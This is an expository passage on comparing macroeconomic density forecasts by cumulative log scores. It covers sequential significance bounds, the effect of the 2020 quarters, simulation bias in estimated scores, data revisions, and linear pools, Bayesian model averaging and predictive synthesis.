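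The fluctuation test's null hypothesis is that the models are equally good at every date, so the test can also reject it when one model has a constant lead. Giacomini and Rossi's second test is for a one-time reversal, and it splits the statistic into a part for the average gap and a part for the change. It suits a single large switch, while the fluctuation test suits gradual change.

Rossi compared two forecasts of the pound–dollar exchange rate, one based on interest rate differences and the other a random walk. Their mean squared errors since 1973 were 0.0249 and 0.0245, and the difference was not significant in ordinary tests. The fluctuation test showed that the interest rate model was better in the mid-1980s but not afterwards.

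Data preparation can also make a model's performance appear to change. In a draft paper, Giacomini and Rossi compared how well a DSGE model of the European economy and small Bayesian VARs fitted the data in moving windows of 70 quarters. The DSGE model seemed to improve greatly from the early 1990s, but they had removed a trend calculated from the whole sample. When they recalculated the trend within each window, the DSGE model's advantage disappeared, and a VAR with two lags did better at all but the last few dates.

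### A bound that holds at every date

Someone following a cumulative curve checks it every quarter, and applying a 5 percent test at each check raises the chance of at least one false alarm well above 5 percent. With 20 evenly spaced checks, that chance is about 25 percent. A simple bound on it holds for any number of checks, provided the hypothesis being tested is that the benchmark's densities are correct.

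Let Mₜ be e raised to the model's cumulative relative score after t quarters, with M₀ = 1. Each quarter multiplies it by pₐ(y)/p_b(y), the model's density at the outcome divided by the benchmark's. If the benchmark's density is correct, the expected value of that multiplier, given everything known beforehand, is

∫ [pₐ(y)/p_b(y)] p_b(y) dy = ∫ pₐ(y) dy = 1.

The expected value of M next quarter is therefore its value now. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale, and it behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. (If the benchmark gives zero density to some outcomes that the model allows, the expected multiplier is below 1, and the bound still holds.)

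Suppose an observer stops the first time M reaches 20, or after n quarters if it never does. In a fair game, no stopping rule changes the expected winnings, so the expected value of M at that point is 1. M is never negative, and it is at least 20 whenever the observer stopped because it had reached 20. Hence

20 × (probability that M reaches 20) ≤ 1.

If the benchmark's densities are correct, the probability that a rival model's cumulative lead ever reaches ln 20, or 3.0 log points, is at most 1 in 20, however long the sample is. This follows from a general inequality that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. A lead of 3 log points at any date is therefore significant evidence against the benchmark's densities at the 5 percent level, and no prior odds are necessary.

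If the wide forecast is correct, M is between 20 and 40 when it first passes 20, because the narrow forecast's density is never more than twice the wide one's. The true probability that M ever passes 20 therefore lies between 1 in 40 and 1 in 20, so the bound is fairly tight in this case.

The bound requires some discipline:

- **One rival, chosen in advance.** With ten rivals, a lead of 3 by any of them is less surprising. Requiring a lead of ln 200, or 5.3, keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 percent.
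- **A fixed start date.** Restarting the curve at its lowest point adds a lead that the bound does not cover.
- **One-quarter-ahead densities, accurately calculated.** Multi-step forecasts overlap, so their product is not a martingale, and simulation noise can also distort it.

The hypothesis is also hard to satisfy. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014), in *Alternative Tests for Correct Specification of Conditional Predictive Densities*, found that US professional forecasters' densities for growth and inflation were misspecified, as were a standard DSGE model's according to at least one of their tests. A lead of 3 over such a benchmark mostly confirms that the benchmark is wrong, and doesn't show that the model is right or will keep its lead. In the earlier example, the two forecasts were equally far from the truth, yet each will sooner or later lead the other by 3.

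In the 2021 preprint *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Yo Joong Choe and Aaditya Ramdas drop the assumption that either forecaster is right. They construct a range for the average score difference so far that is valid at all dates at once, so an observer can stop at any time. Their main results assume score differences have a known limit. The narrow forecast's relative log score has no lower limit, so an economist would have to use a bounded score or accept an approximation.

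Another option is Giacomini and Rossi's sequential test of equal average performance, which starts after a historical sample of T quarters. At the 5 percent level, its critical value in quarter t is √(2.80² + ln(t/T)), which rises from 2.80 at the start to 2.92 once the sample has doubled.

### How few recessions there are

Amisano and Geweke's evaluation period of 184 quarters is one of the longest in this literature, but it includes only seven US recessions. A period from 1985 to 2021 would include four. Quarters within one recession share the same cause and often the same forecast errors, so the effective sample size for judging performance in recessions is closer to the number of recessions than to the number of quarters.

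In the example with growth of 2.5 and 3.5 percent, the narrow forecast gains an average of 0.224 in a calm quarter and loses 8.68 in a crash with growth of −3. It is better in the long run if crashes occur in fewer than 2.5 percent of quarters, or less than once in ten years. The sample had one crash in 21 quarters. A 95 percent confidence interval for the true frequency runs from 0.1 to 24 percent, so these data can't show which forecast is better.

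Even if an evaluation period ran for 37 years and contained four such crashes, the interval would run from about 0.7 to 7 percent, which still includes 2.5. No choice of test can remove this uncertainty, because it comes from the small number of crashes. Data from other countries or earlier decades could reduce it, if the same forecasting method is plausible for them.

### Dropping the 2020 quarters

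The pandemic can dominate a total so much that the rest of the sample has little effect on it. Ferreira and colleagues report these cumulative differences in tail-weighted log scores for US output growth, averaged over horizons of one to eight quarters. The last row is the first minus the second. The scale of the numbers is uncertain, but this doesn't affect their signs or relative sizes.

| Period | Against the version without skewness | Against the version without feedback |
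|---|---|---|
| Whole period, 1975–2023 | −4,577.3 | +1,085.0 |
| Pandemic, 2020–2021 | −4,530.3 | +1,108.2 |
| All other quarters | −47.0 | −23.2 |

The pandemic accounts for 99 percent of the model's deficit in the first comparison. In the second, dropping it turns a large lead into a small deficit. Neither whole-period difference is statistically significant, nor is the −4,530.3. As in the crash table, the quarters that produce a huge gap also greatly increase the variance. In the Great Moderation, by contrast, a gain of only 19.7 over the version without skewness is significant at the 1 percent level.

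There are good reasons to show results without 2020. The remaining total describes how the models did in the other 40-odd years, and tests on it have more power. Few users expect a quarterly macroeconomic model to forecast that governments would close much of the economy to stop a virus, as they did that year.

Dropping quarters because their outcomes were extreme favours models that treat extremes as impossible. In the crash table, dropping quarter 21 returns the researcher to the first row, where the narrow forecast leads by 4.49 with a significant statistic of 2.68. The result would be the same however often such crashes occurred, as long as the researcher dropped every one. A model with an outlier component scores slightly lower in every calm quarter in return for protection against extremes, and dropping the extreme quarters removes the benefit of that protection.

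A researcher can exclude forecasts issued after the end of March 2020, because everyone knew by then that lockdowns had begun. Choosing exclusions from information available at the time doesn't reward false confidence, and the martingale bound still holds if M stays unchanged in the excluded quarters. A forecast issued in early 2019 for the spring of 2020 differs from others made that year only in its outcome, so it belongs in the main total. A second total without it can show how much the result depends on the pandemic.

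## Can the calculation itself distort the curve?

The calculation can distort the curve, especially in quarters with extreme outcomes. Most macroeconomic predictive densities have no formula, so researchers estimate the density at the outcome from simulated draws, and few draws land near extreme outcomes. In one three-variable VAR, changing only the random seed moved the score for one quarter of 1980 by 4 to 5 log points. The choice of data vintage can matter as much.

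### From draws to a density

If a model's parameters were known, its density for the next quarter would usually be normal. A Bayesian forecast averages such densities over all plausible parameter values, and that average rarely has a formula. Researchers therefore use simulation to draw thousands of parameter values θ₁, …, θ_M in proportion to their plausibility given the data and the prior. They commonly compute a log score from these draws in one of three ways.

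The most direct is to calculate the density of the outcome under each draw and average the results:

p̂(y) = (1/M) × [p(y | θ₁) + … + p(y | θ_M)].

This requires a formula for the density given the parameters, which may not exist if the variable of interest is a complicated transformation of the model's variables. The alternatives start by simulating one future value for each parameter draw.

The quadratic approximation fits a normal distribution to the simulated forecasts, using only their mean and variance. Economists usually credit it to Malin Adolfson, Jesper Lindé and Mattias Villani. Clark and Ravazzolo scored their forecasts this way.

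Kernel smoothing replaces each simulated forecast with a small bell curve and averages the curves. A standard rule sets the width of each curve to 1.06 times the standard deviation of the simulated forecasts, divided by the fifth root of their number.

### How accurate are they?

Krüger and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data for which they knew the exact forecast density, a fat-tailed distribution of the kind that macroeconomic models produce. Averaging over parameters was much more accurate. On the log score, averaging over 50 parameter draws gave a more accurate density than smoothing 20,000 simulated forecasts.

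They then forecast US GDP growth for 74 quarters, from 1996 to 2014, with an autoregression whose shocks switch between two sizes. They ran the exercise 16 times with different random seeds. Averaging over parameters gave the steadiest scores at every number of draws, while the smoothed scores varied substantially between runs when there were few draws.

Smoothing fails in the tails because the estimate there depends on the nearest draw. Suppose a researcher smooths 10,000 draws from the narrow forecast, so each bell has a standard deviation of 0.17. The lowest draw is typically about −1.85. If growth is −3, the smoothed score is then about −32, although the exact score is −13.42. If the lowest draw happens to be −2.2 instead, the smoothed score is about −20, so changing one draw out of 10,000 moves the score by 12 log points.

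### What a fitted normal hides

More draws make the other two methods more accurate, but they can't make a fitted normal accurate if the forecast isn't normal. The undecided model from earlier gives the narrow and wide forecasts a probability of one half each. Its density has fatter tails than the fitted normal, even though both have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.58.

| Growth outcome | Exact log score | Score from the fitted normal | Error |
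|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −1.30 | −1.43 | −0.13 |
| 4 | −2.44 | −2.18 | +0.26 |
| −3 | −5.43 | −6.38 | −0.95 |
| −6 | −10.31 | −14.18 | −3.87 |

A fat-tailed model earns most of its advantage in extreme quarters, and the fitted normal removes much of it.

Fitting a normal distribution also removes skewness. Suppose a forecaster sees a 90 percent chance of normal times, with growth centred on 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and a 10 percent chance of a recession, with growth centred on −2.5 and a standard deviation of 2. The overall mean is 2. Growth rates of −3 and 7 are equally far from it, so the fitted normal gives them the same score. In the forecast itself, the density at −3 is about 1,300 times the density at 7.

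Krüger and colleagues show that the score from a fitted normal is equivalent to the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which uses only the forecast's mean and variance. This rule is proper, so forecasters can't improve their expected score by misreporting what they believe. But it isn't strictly proper, because any two forecasts with the same mean and variance get the same score in every quarter. Krüger and colleagues think the approximation may do little harm in practice, which is reasonable when the models differ mainly in the centre or width of their forecasts, though the approximation is a poor way to find out whether fat tails or skewness help.

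### When a few draws decide the score

Averaging over parameters is the best of the three methods, but it also has a problem with outliers. Suppose a model assigns 99 percent probability to a standard deviation of growth of 1 and 1 percent to a standard deviation of 2, with the mean fixed at 2. If a researcher takes 100 parameter draws, on average one will have the larger standard deviation, but the number varies from run to run.

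| Draws with the larger standard deviation | Chance | Score if growth is 2.5 | Score if growth is −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | −1.04 | −13.42 |
| 1 | 37% | −1.05 | −9.33 |
| 2 | 18% | −1.05 | −8.64 |
| 3 | 6% | −1.06 | −8.24 |

The exact scores are −1.05 in the calm quarter and −9.33 in the crash. Every run comes close to the exact score in the calm quarter. In the crash, a single draw accounts for 98 percent of the estimated density, and a run without such a draw gives a score more than 4 log points too low.

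The errors do not cancel out across runs. The estimated density is right on average, but its logarithm is too low on average, because an underestimate lowers the logarithm more than an equally large overestimate raises it. Here the estimated score averages −10.6, which is 1.3 too low.

Gustafsson and Villani (2026), in *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers*, give a formula for this bias. Write p for the exact density and p̂ for the estimate. For small errors,

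ln p̂ ≈ ln p + (p̂ − p)/p − (p̂ − p)²/(2p²).

The middle term averages zero, because p̂ is right on average. The last term does not, so

bias of ln p̂ ≈ −Var(p̂)/(2p²).

The variance of the estimated score is about Var(p̂)/p², twice the size of the bias, so a noisy score also tends to be too low. The bias formula is accurate only when the errors are small. In the example, it gives −0.48 with 100 draws, where the actual bias is −1.3, and −0.05 with 1,000 draws.

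They also work out the bias for a model in which only the mean is unknown. If the variables number K, the effective number of draws is M, and c is the variance of the uncertainty about the mean relative to the variance of the shocks, then

bias ≈ −(1/2M) × [(1 + c²/(1 + 2c))^(K/2) × exp(c D²/((1 + c)(1 + 2c))) − 1],

where D is the distance of the outcome from the forecast's centre, measured in the standard deviations of the shocks. M is usually smaller than the number of draws a researcher stores, because successive draws resemble each other.

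The bias depends on the exponential of the squared distance, so it is negligible at moderate distances and then grows rapidly in size. With one variable, c = 0.25 and 1,000 effective draws, it is −0.01 at five standard deviations, −0.06 at six and −0.35 at seven. More data reduces c and therefore the bias. More variables make the bias worse, partly because outcomes tend to lie further from the centre in more dimensions. Real models have many more unknown parameters than this one, so their bias can be substantial at less extreme outcomes.

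### One quarter of 1980

Gustafsson and Villani tested the standard method, averaging over parameters, on a four-lag VAR with normal shocks for US GDP growth, inflation and the federal funds rate. They trained it on data from 1959 to 1969 and scored the 200 quarters from 1970 to 2019. Each quarter required a separate simulation, with 5,000 draws.

They wanted to use the total score to choose the model's shrinkage parameter, which controls how far the data can move the coefficients from the prior. A larger value allows more movement. They repeated the exercise five times with new random draws, and did the same with an alternative method, the difference of two marginal likelihoods.

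The standard method chose 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.80, while the alternative chose 0.55 four times and 0.50 once. The model and the data were the same each time, so the wide spread in the standard method's choices is entirely simulation noise.

Much of it came from the third quarter of 1980. The federal funds rate fell unexpectedly that quarter, while the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker was fighting inflation with tight monetary policy. The outcome lay very far out in the tail of the VAR's forecast. Over 200 runs, the standard method's score for the quarter varied widely, and most runs put it below the alternative's estimate, as the bias formula predicts. Even with 20,000 draws instead of 5,000, the score could differ by 4 to 5 log points between runs. On the Kass and Raftery scale, a gap of that size between two models counts as strong or very strong evidence.

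A cumulative curve adds up the quarterly scores, so an error in a 1980 score shifts every later point by the same amount. Someone reading the curve through 2019 might mistake that shift for a lasting difference between the models.

### Subtracting two marginal likelihoods

The chain rule also lets researchers calculate the total score by subtracting the estimated log marginal likelihood of the training sample from that of all the data, without estimating the density of any individual quarter.

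The gain in accuracy comes from where the simulation takes place. One method, published by Siddhartha Chib in 1995, rearranges Bayes' rule:

marginal likelihood = likelihood × prior / posterior density.

The equation holds at any parameter value, so a researcher can choose one near the peak of the posterior. Formulas give the likelihood and the prior at that point. Only the posterior density needs simulation, and thousands of draws lie close to the chosen point. An outlier such as 1980Q3 enters through the likelihood, which is calculated exactly.

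Chib's method needs a simulation algorithm called the Gibbs sampler. Bridge sampling, which compares the posterior with a simpler distribution fitted to the same draws, works with a wider range of models. The Laplace approximation replaces simulation with two numerical optimisations. It is fast, and often accurate unless the training sample is small.

Computing a single quarter's score as the difference between two log marginal likelihoods has a clear weakness. The marginal likelihoods up to that quarter and up to the one before each have their own simulation error, so the two variances add up. In calm quarters, the standard method is more precise. Gustafsson and Villani found that the difference is more precise over longer periods. The standard method's errors accumulate with every quarter, while the error in the difference stays about the same whether the period is 10 quarters or 200.

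Two marginal likelihoods give only the curve's endpoint, and plotting all 200 quarters would take 201 of them. A sensible compromise is to use the standard method for ordinary quarters, compute the scores for extreme quarters as differences of log marginal likelihoods, and check the endpoint against the total from the two marginal likelihoods.

A small experiment supports replacing the estimates for only the extreme observations. It compared two versions of a regression, differing only in their priors, on the finishing times of 35 Scottish hill races with known exact scores. A diagnostic flagged two or three races per run as unreliable. When Gustafsson and Villani re-estimated those races with the standard method, the two versions' scores overlapped across 400 runs, so the random seed could determine which version scored higher. Re-estimating them with marginal likelihoods separated the versions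 clearly.

The approach also needs an accurate marginal likelihood, which is hard to compute for very large models. The subtraction works only if the chain rule applies. Scores for several quarters ahead, for single variables of a VAR or from rolling samples don't add up to a marginal likelihood, so they need another remedy.

One remedy is to average over some parameters, such as the unknown variance, with a formula where one exists, and to use simulation only for the rest. In a simple normal model, this greatly reduced both the bias and the noise at extreme outcomes, though the marginal likelihoods still did better.

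The sequential algorithm of Chopin and colleagues produces every quarter's or month's density in one pass through the data, but its simulation error accumulates. Their estimate of the marginal likelihood is right on average, but its logarithm had a variance of about 8 between their runs on artificial data. If the approximation above holds, the logarithm was therefore about 4 log points too low on average. Much of that error may cancel in a comparison of two similar models, but there is no reason to expect it to cancel between a model with thin tails and one with fat tails.

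### Fat-tailed errors

Gustafsson and Villani also gave their VAR t-distributed shocks with five degrees of freedom, which make large surprises much more likely. This model assigned the 1980Q3 outcome enough density for the standard method to estimate that quarter's score reliably. They repeated the full evaluation 50 times, with 2,000 draws per simulation.

| Method | Average total score | Standard deviation between runs | Time (seconds) |
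|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over parameters | −921.34 | 0.54 | 27.0 |
| Difference of marginal likelihoods, Chib | −921.22 | 0.14 | 2.5 |
| Difference of marginal likelihoods, bridge sampling | −921.20 | 0.09 | 470.5 |

The averages now agree to within 0.14 log points. Bridge sampling took so long because of the algorithm that produced its draws. The bridge step took only a tiny fraction of the time.

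The standard method is noisy even here. If the scores of two similar models each have a standard deviation of 0.54 between runs, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.76, so a lead of 1 log point could easily change sign with another seed.

A researcher who wants to show that a fat-tailed model beats a normal one has to score both, so the calculation still needs care. The standard method tends to score the normal model too low in the quarters where the fat-tailed model gains most. It therefore tends to exaggerate the gain, and a jump in the curve during a crisis may be partly an artefact.

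### Which vintage counts as the outcome?

Even when a predictive density is computed exactly, its score depends on which version of the outcome is used, because statistical offices keep revising their data. Clements and Galvão (2022), in *Density forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressive models*, note that researchers routinely score forecasts against the first release, a slightly later one or the latest figures. Lerch and colleagues took each outcome from the data set published two quarters after the quarter being forecast. Those figures are close to what forecasters faced at the time, but official definitions can still change between the data used to estimate a model and the outcome used to score it.

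Data revisions tend to matter most when the curve is moving fastest. Kuang (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data*, gives two American examples. In 2011 the Bureau of Economic Analysis revised its estimate of the 2007–2009 fall in GDP from 4.1 to 5.1 percent. In 2014 it revised its first-quarter estimate from growth to contraction.

Suppose the 2007–2009 fall had been spread evenly over six quarters. Annualized growth would have been about −2.7 percent on the old figures and −3.4 percent on the new ones. The narrow forecast would trail the wide one by 46 log points over the recession on the old figures and by 61 on the new ones, so the revision alone would widen the gap by 15 log points.

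Revisions can also change which forecast scores better. Suppose the narrow forecast is exactly right about first releases, which have a standard deviation of 1 around its centre. It then gains an average of 0.32 log points a quarter on the wide forecast. If later revisions are independent of the first release and also have a standard deviation of 1, the revised figures have a variance of 2, and the narrow forecast loses an average of 0.06 log points a quarter to the wide one when scored against them. Both results are valid, because first releases suit a trader who reacts to the announcement and revised figures suit a central bank that cares about the actual state of the economy.

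The vintage also affects the data that go into the models. *Forecasts with Bayesian vector autoregressions under real time conditions* (Pfarrhofer, 2020) compared VARs with 3, 6 and 11 variables for the United States and the euro area, with constant or drifting coefficients. One set of forecasts used the data available each month, and the other used today's data cut off at the same dates. Pfarrhofer scored both sets against the final vintage, so any difference in scores came from the inputs.

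The two sets ranked the models differently. Missing values and revisions mattered much more for the euro area than for the United States, and larger models with drifting coefficients were affected least. A researcher who reruns past forecasts on today's data may therefore choose a model that would not have ranked first at the time. Recalculating the curve with a second vintage as the outcome takes little work because the forecasts stay the same, and a model's lead is easier to trust if it holds under both vintages.

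### Checks

It helps to rerun everything with new random seeds and report how much the gap between the models varies. Agreement between seeds is reassuring in calm periods but less so after an outlier, because most runs can miss the same rare draws. Increasing the number of draws also helps. The bias is negative, so a score that keeps rising as the draws increase is probably still too low.

Pooling the draws from several runs before taking logarithms is more accurate than averaging the runs' scores. In the example with 100 draws, averaging the scores of ten runs would still give about −10.6 for the crash quarter, because averaging reduces the noise but not the bias. Pooling the 1,000 draws would give about −9.4, close to the exact −9.33.

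Plotting each quarter's relative score next to the cumulative curve makes simulation errors easier to spot, because an error appears as a single bar whose height changes with the random seed. For any quarter with a large bar, it helps to calculate what share of the estimated density comes from the few largest draws. If one draw out of thousands accounts for a tenth of it, the score needs to be calculated another way. Plotting densities on a logarithmic axis can also reveal errors in the tails. When Gustafsson and Villani repeated a small simulation 50 times, the estimated densities looked accurate on an ordinary axis, and the tail errors showed up only on the logarithmic one.

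The CRPS is a useful check because it can be computed directly from simulated forecasts, without a density estimate. With the sign set so that higher is better, it is half the average distance between pairs of draws, minus the average distance from the draws to the outcome. If three draws, 1, 2 and 3, represent the narrow forecast and growth is −3, the average distance to the outcome is 5, and half the average distance between draws (counting each draw's zero distance to itself) is 0.44. The estimate is therefore −4.56, against an exact value of −4.44. This error is smaller than the error in the log score estimated from 10,000 smoothed draws.

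Krüger and colleagues prove that this estimate converges to the correct value for any forecast with a finite mean, but their proofs for the log score need much stricter conditions.

The two scores can disagree for legitimate reasons. But if the disagreement comes entirely from one quarter whose log score changes with the random seed, the calculation is the more likely cause.

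## Can a model with a negative cumulative score still be worth using?

A model with a negative cumulative score can still be worth using in combination with the model that beat it. It can improve the combined forecast if it gave far more density than the leader to the outcomes that the leader predicted worst. In the running example, with 20 calm quarters and one crash, the wide forecast finishes 3.31 log points behind the narrow one, but a combination that gives the wide forecast a weight of about 11 percent finishes 5.46 log points ahead of the narrow one. Nobody could have known that weight before the crash, and weights learned from past scores can adjust too late.

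### The linear pool

A linear pool is a weighted average of density forecasts. If a is the leader's density, b the trailing model's and w the weight on the trailing model, then

pool density = (1 − w) a(y) + w b(y).

The weights have to sum to one, and none can be negative. With a weight of −0.1 on the wide forecast and 1.1 on the narrow one, the combined density would be negative at growth of −3 percent. Diebold and colleagues point out that point forecasts differ in this respect, because a negative weight on a poor forecaster can help.

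Write rₜ for the trailing model's density at the outcome in quarter t divided by the leader's. The pool's total lead over the leader is then

G(w) = sum of ln (1 + w (rₜ − 1)).

At w = 0, the pool's lead over the better model is zero and its slope is the sum of (rₜ − 1), where rₜ is the trailing model's density divided by the leader's. The slope falls as w rises, so some positive weight on the trailing model improves the score exactly when the slope at zero is positive, which means the average of rₜ is above 1. Geweke and Amisano's *Optimal Prediction Pools* (2011) gives the same condition.

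The cumulative score depends instead on the average of ln rₜ, and the logarithm shrinks very large ratios. In the example, the ratio is 0.55 in each calm quarter and about 5,900 in the crash. The average logarithm is −0.16, so the wide forecast has a negative cumulative score, even though the average ratio is 281.

A much milder slump, a single quarter with growth below −0.83 percent after 20 calm quarters, would have been enough to give the wide forecast some weight, even though it would still trail by almost 9.7 log points. The gain may be small, however. With growth of −1 percent, the best weight is 0.036 and adds only 0.07 log points.

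If the leader's densities are correct, the expected value of rₜ is 1, by the same argument that gave the martingale bound, and in the long run no rival model gets any weight. So if a trailing model keeps a clearly positive weight over a long sample, that is evidence that the leader's densities are wrong.

### How much weight?

| Weight on the wide forecast | Change in score, 20 calm quarters | Change in score, crash | Total lead over the narrow forecast |
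|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.09 | +4.09 | +4.00 |
| 0.05 | −0.46 | +5.69 | +5.23 |
| 0.105 | −0.97 | +6.43 | +5.46 |
| 0.25 | −2.39 | +7.30 | +4.90 |
| 0.50 | −5.11 | +7.99 | +2.88 |
| 1 | −11.99 | +8.68 | −3.31 |

The first 1 percent of weight brings most of the gain, because it makes the density at the crash about 60 times as high as under the narrow forecast alone. After that, doubling the weight adds at most 0.69 to the log score in the crash and roughly doubles the loss in calm quarters. The exact weight is not critical, since the cumulative score changes little between weights of 0.05 and 0.25.

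The best weight on the wide forecast is close to the share of crash quarters, 1/21, divided by 0.45, the fraction by which its density is lower than the other forecast's in a calm quarter. This weight depends on how often crashes happen and hardly at all on how deep they are. One crash is too few to estimate that frequency precisely, so the best weight for the future could be almost zero or about one half.

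### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging also combines densities, but it weights each one by its model's posterior probability. After the 20 calm quarters, the wide forecast's posterior probability is about 6 in a million, so the averaged forecast scores only 0.04 higher than the narrow one in the crash.

With even prior odds, the total score of the averaged forecast is the logarithm of the average of the two models' marginal likelihoods. It is never more than ln 2 (0.69) below the better model's total, and never above it, even if the models forecast well at different times. Model averaging therefore protects well against choosing the wrong model.

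If the same 21 quarters occurred ten times, the narrow forecast would lead by 33 log points and the wide forecast's posterior probability would be about 4 in a quadrillion. The wide forecast's best weight in the pool would still be 0.105, and the pool's lead would be 55 log points. Diebold and colleagues say that in such cases Bayesian model averaging "actually fails to average". The method assumes that one of the models is true, so more data only concentrate the probability on one model.

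*Prediction with Misspecified Models*, by Geweke and Amisano, gives a similar example. One model predicts well most of the time but gives one range of outcomes a probability below 0.001, when the true figure is about 0.05. The other covers that range but also gives a probability of 0.25 to outcomes that almost never occur. Over 100 observations, their expected scores are −269.1 and −307.5. The best pool gives the second model a weight of 9 percent and scores −230.3, close to the −225.3 of the true distribution. Model averaging gives the second model a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

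In a comparison of a DSGE model, a VAR and a factor model of the US economy, model averaging also put essentially all its weight on the factor model from the early 1970s onwards. This included 1985–2007, when the VAR was forecasting better.

### When the best model gets no weight

With three or more models, even the model with the highest cumulative score can get zero weight in the best pool. *Optimal Prediction Pools* gives an example with two periods. The first model gives both outcomes a density of 0.4. The second gives them 0.1 and 1.0, and the third gives them 1.0 and 0.1. The first model has the highest total, −1.83 against −2.30 for each of the others. But an equal mixture of the other two gives both outcomes a density of 0.55, for a total of −1.20, and putting any weight on the first model lowers that total.

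In one study's daily S&P 500 data, the best single model was a GARCH model with fat-tailed shocks. A pool of two lower-scoring models, a hidden-state model and another GARCH variant, beat it by 37 log points. In the best pool of all three, the hidden-state model had the smallest weight, but dropping it lowered the pool's score the most, by 31 log points. Dropping the fat-tailed GARCH model, which had the largest weight, lowered the score by 16. A small weight or a negative cumulative score therefore doesn't mean that a model adds little to a pool.

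### Weights that arrive late

These optimal weights are all calculated with hindsight. A forecaster has to set weights each quarter using only the scores so far, which works badly in the example. The table compares five methods, assuming growth returns to 2.5 percent from quarter 22 onward.

| Method | Weight on the wide forecast in the crash | Lead over the narrow forecast, quarter 21 | Lead, quarter 26 |
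|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed weight, with hindsight | 0.105 | +5.46 | +5.22 |
| Equal weights | 0.5 | +2.88 | +1.60 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 0.000006 | −0.66 | −0.69 |
| Best weight on past data, updated each quarter | 0 | −0.26 | −0.48 |
| Dynamic model averaging | 0.009 | +3.02 | +0.66 |

The fourth method starts with a weight of one half on the wide forecast, drops that forecast after one calm quarter, and has no protection when the crash comes. Dynamic model averaging discounts old evidence, here by multiplying the log of the odds by 0.9 before each new quarter. This keeps a little weight on the wide forecast, so the method gains in the crash. But the weight jumps to 97 percent just as growth recovers, and the method loses most of that gain within five quarters. Equal weights do better than any method that updates its weights.

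Model weights are easier to learn from long samples with many shocks. On the S&P 500 returns, weights that Geweke and Amisano updated every day for 29 years finished only 3 log points behind the best fixed weights and about 48 ahead of the best single model. Quarterly macroeconomic data contain only a few recessions to learn from.

### Pools whose weights move

*Dynamic prediction pools* (Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide, 2016) treats the weight on each model as unknown and changing over time. Its method keeps a probability distribution over possible weights and shifts it towards those that would have given the latest outcome more density. The paper pools two versions of the Smets–Wouters DSGE model to forecast US output growth and inflation from 1992 to 2011. The version with financial frictions, which uses the spread between corporate bond and Treasury yields, forecast better than the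 other version in periods of financial distress and worse in tranquil ones.

*Combining Models for Forecasting and Policy Analysis* (2015), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, compares two versions of a model, one with financial frictions and one without, and a pool that combines their forecasts. In January 2009, the version with frictions forecast the output slump of late 2008 as well as the Blue Chip survey did, while the other version missed it entirely. The pool used only information available at the time, yet it was nearly as accurate as the better model for most of the period, including the Great Recession.

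This is the best evidence against the criticism that the weights move too late. They probably moved in time because financial stress began well before output collapsed, so the version with frictions could build up a record first. There was no such warning before the pandemic. One reader commented under the post that the weights had swung too few times to justify much faith in predictions of the next swing, which is a fair objection because the sample has two turbulent episodes.

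### Are equal weights good enough?

For the three US models, from 1966 to 2010, the best fixed weights gave an average score of −5.8008 and equal weights gave −5.8028, a difference of less than 0.4 log points over all 179 quarters. Both pools beat the best single model by about 0.30 a quarter. Even from 1985 to 2007, when the VAR dominated, equal weights scored only 0.017 a quarter below it. Equal weights also did well on the S&P 500 returns, but there Geweke and Amisano averaged only the three models that had received positive weights in hindsight.

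That suggests choosing the members of a pool carefully and not fussing over the weights. Diebold and colleagues go partway by penalising departures from equal weights. Their pools of inflation densities from the ECB's survey of professional forecasters beat every individual forecaster.

Pooling well-calibrated forecasts that disagree tends to give a forecast that is too wide. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, explain that a pool's variance is the average variance of its members plus the variance of their centres. For example, an equal-weight pool of two forecasts with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 and 3 percent, has a standard deviation of 1.41. Wu and Griffin correct the pool's probabilities with a curve that they update after each outcome. This generally improved calibration for nine exchange rates and US inflation, but it raised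 accuracy mainly where the original pool was badly calibrated.

### Predictive synthesis

Bayesian predictive synthesis replaces the weighted average with a regression. In the usual version, as described by Chernis and colleagues, the forecaster draws values from each model's density and uses them as explanatory variables for the outcome. The coefficients can change over time, and they need not be positive or sum to one. The regression also has an intercept and an error term, which allow for every model being wrong. If all the forecasts are centred on 2 percent, a linear pool is too, whereas synthesis can estimate a different centre from the data.

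Chernis and colleagues used decision trees to let the coefficients depend on the state of the economy, and found that the gains came mainly from volatile periods such as the financial crisis and the post-pandemic inflation. Matano and Irie (2026), in *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis*, let the weights differ across ranges of the outcome, so one forecast can cover typical values and another the outliers. But they tested this on cinema revenues.

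*Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (Johnson, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) combines one-year-ahead inflation densities from 16 forecasters in the ECB survey. Forecasters often skip rounds, which can change the width of an equal-weight pool even when nobody has changed their forecast. The paper's method uses the forecasts of those who replied to infer what an absent forecaster would have contributed, and widens the combined forecast to allow for the uncertainty.

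Over 57 quarters it scored 32 to 33 log points higher than equal weights, an average of almost 0.6 a quarter. Its root mean squared error was 7 to 8 percent lower. With 20 forecasters the lead was 26 to 31 log points. Weighting forecasters by their past accuracy scored 0.9 log points lower than equal weights.

The gain is large, but it doesn't show that picking the right forecasters beats averaging them. During the inflation surge, the method moved its weight sharply towards the intercept, so it relied less on the forecasters as a group. The cumulative lead also came mostly from the pandemic and the surge. In the middle of the sample, the method lost ground to equal weights, and a central bank that reviewed it then might well have dropped it.
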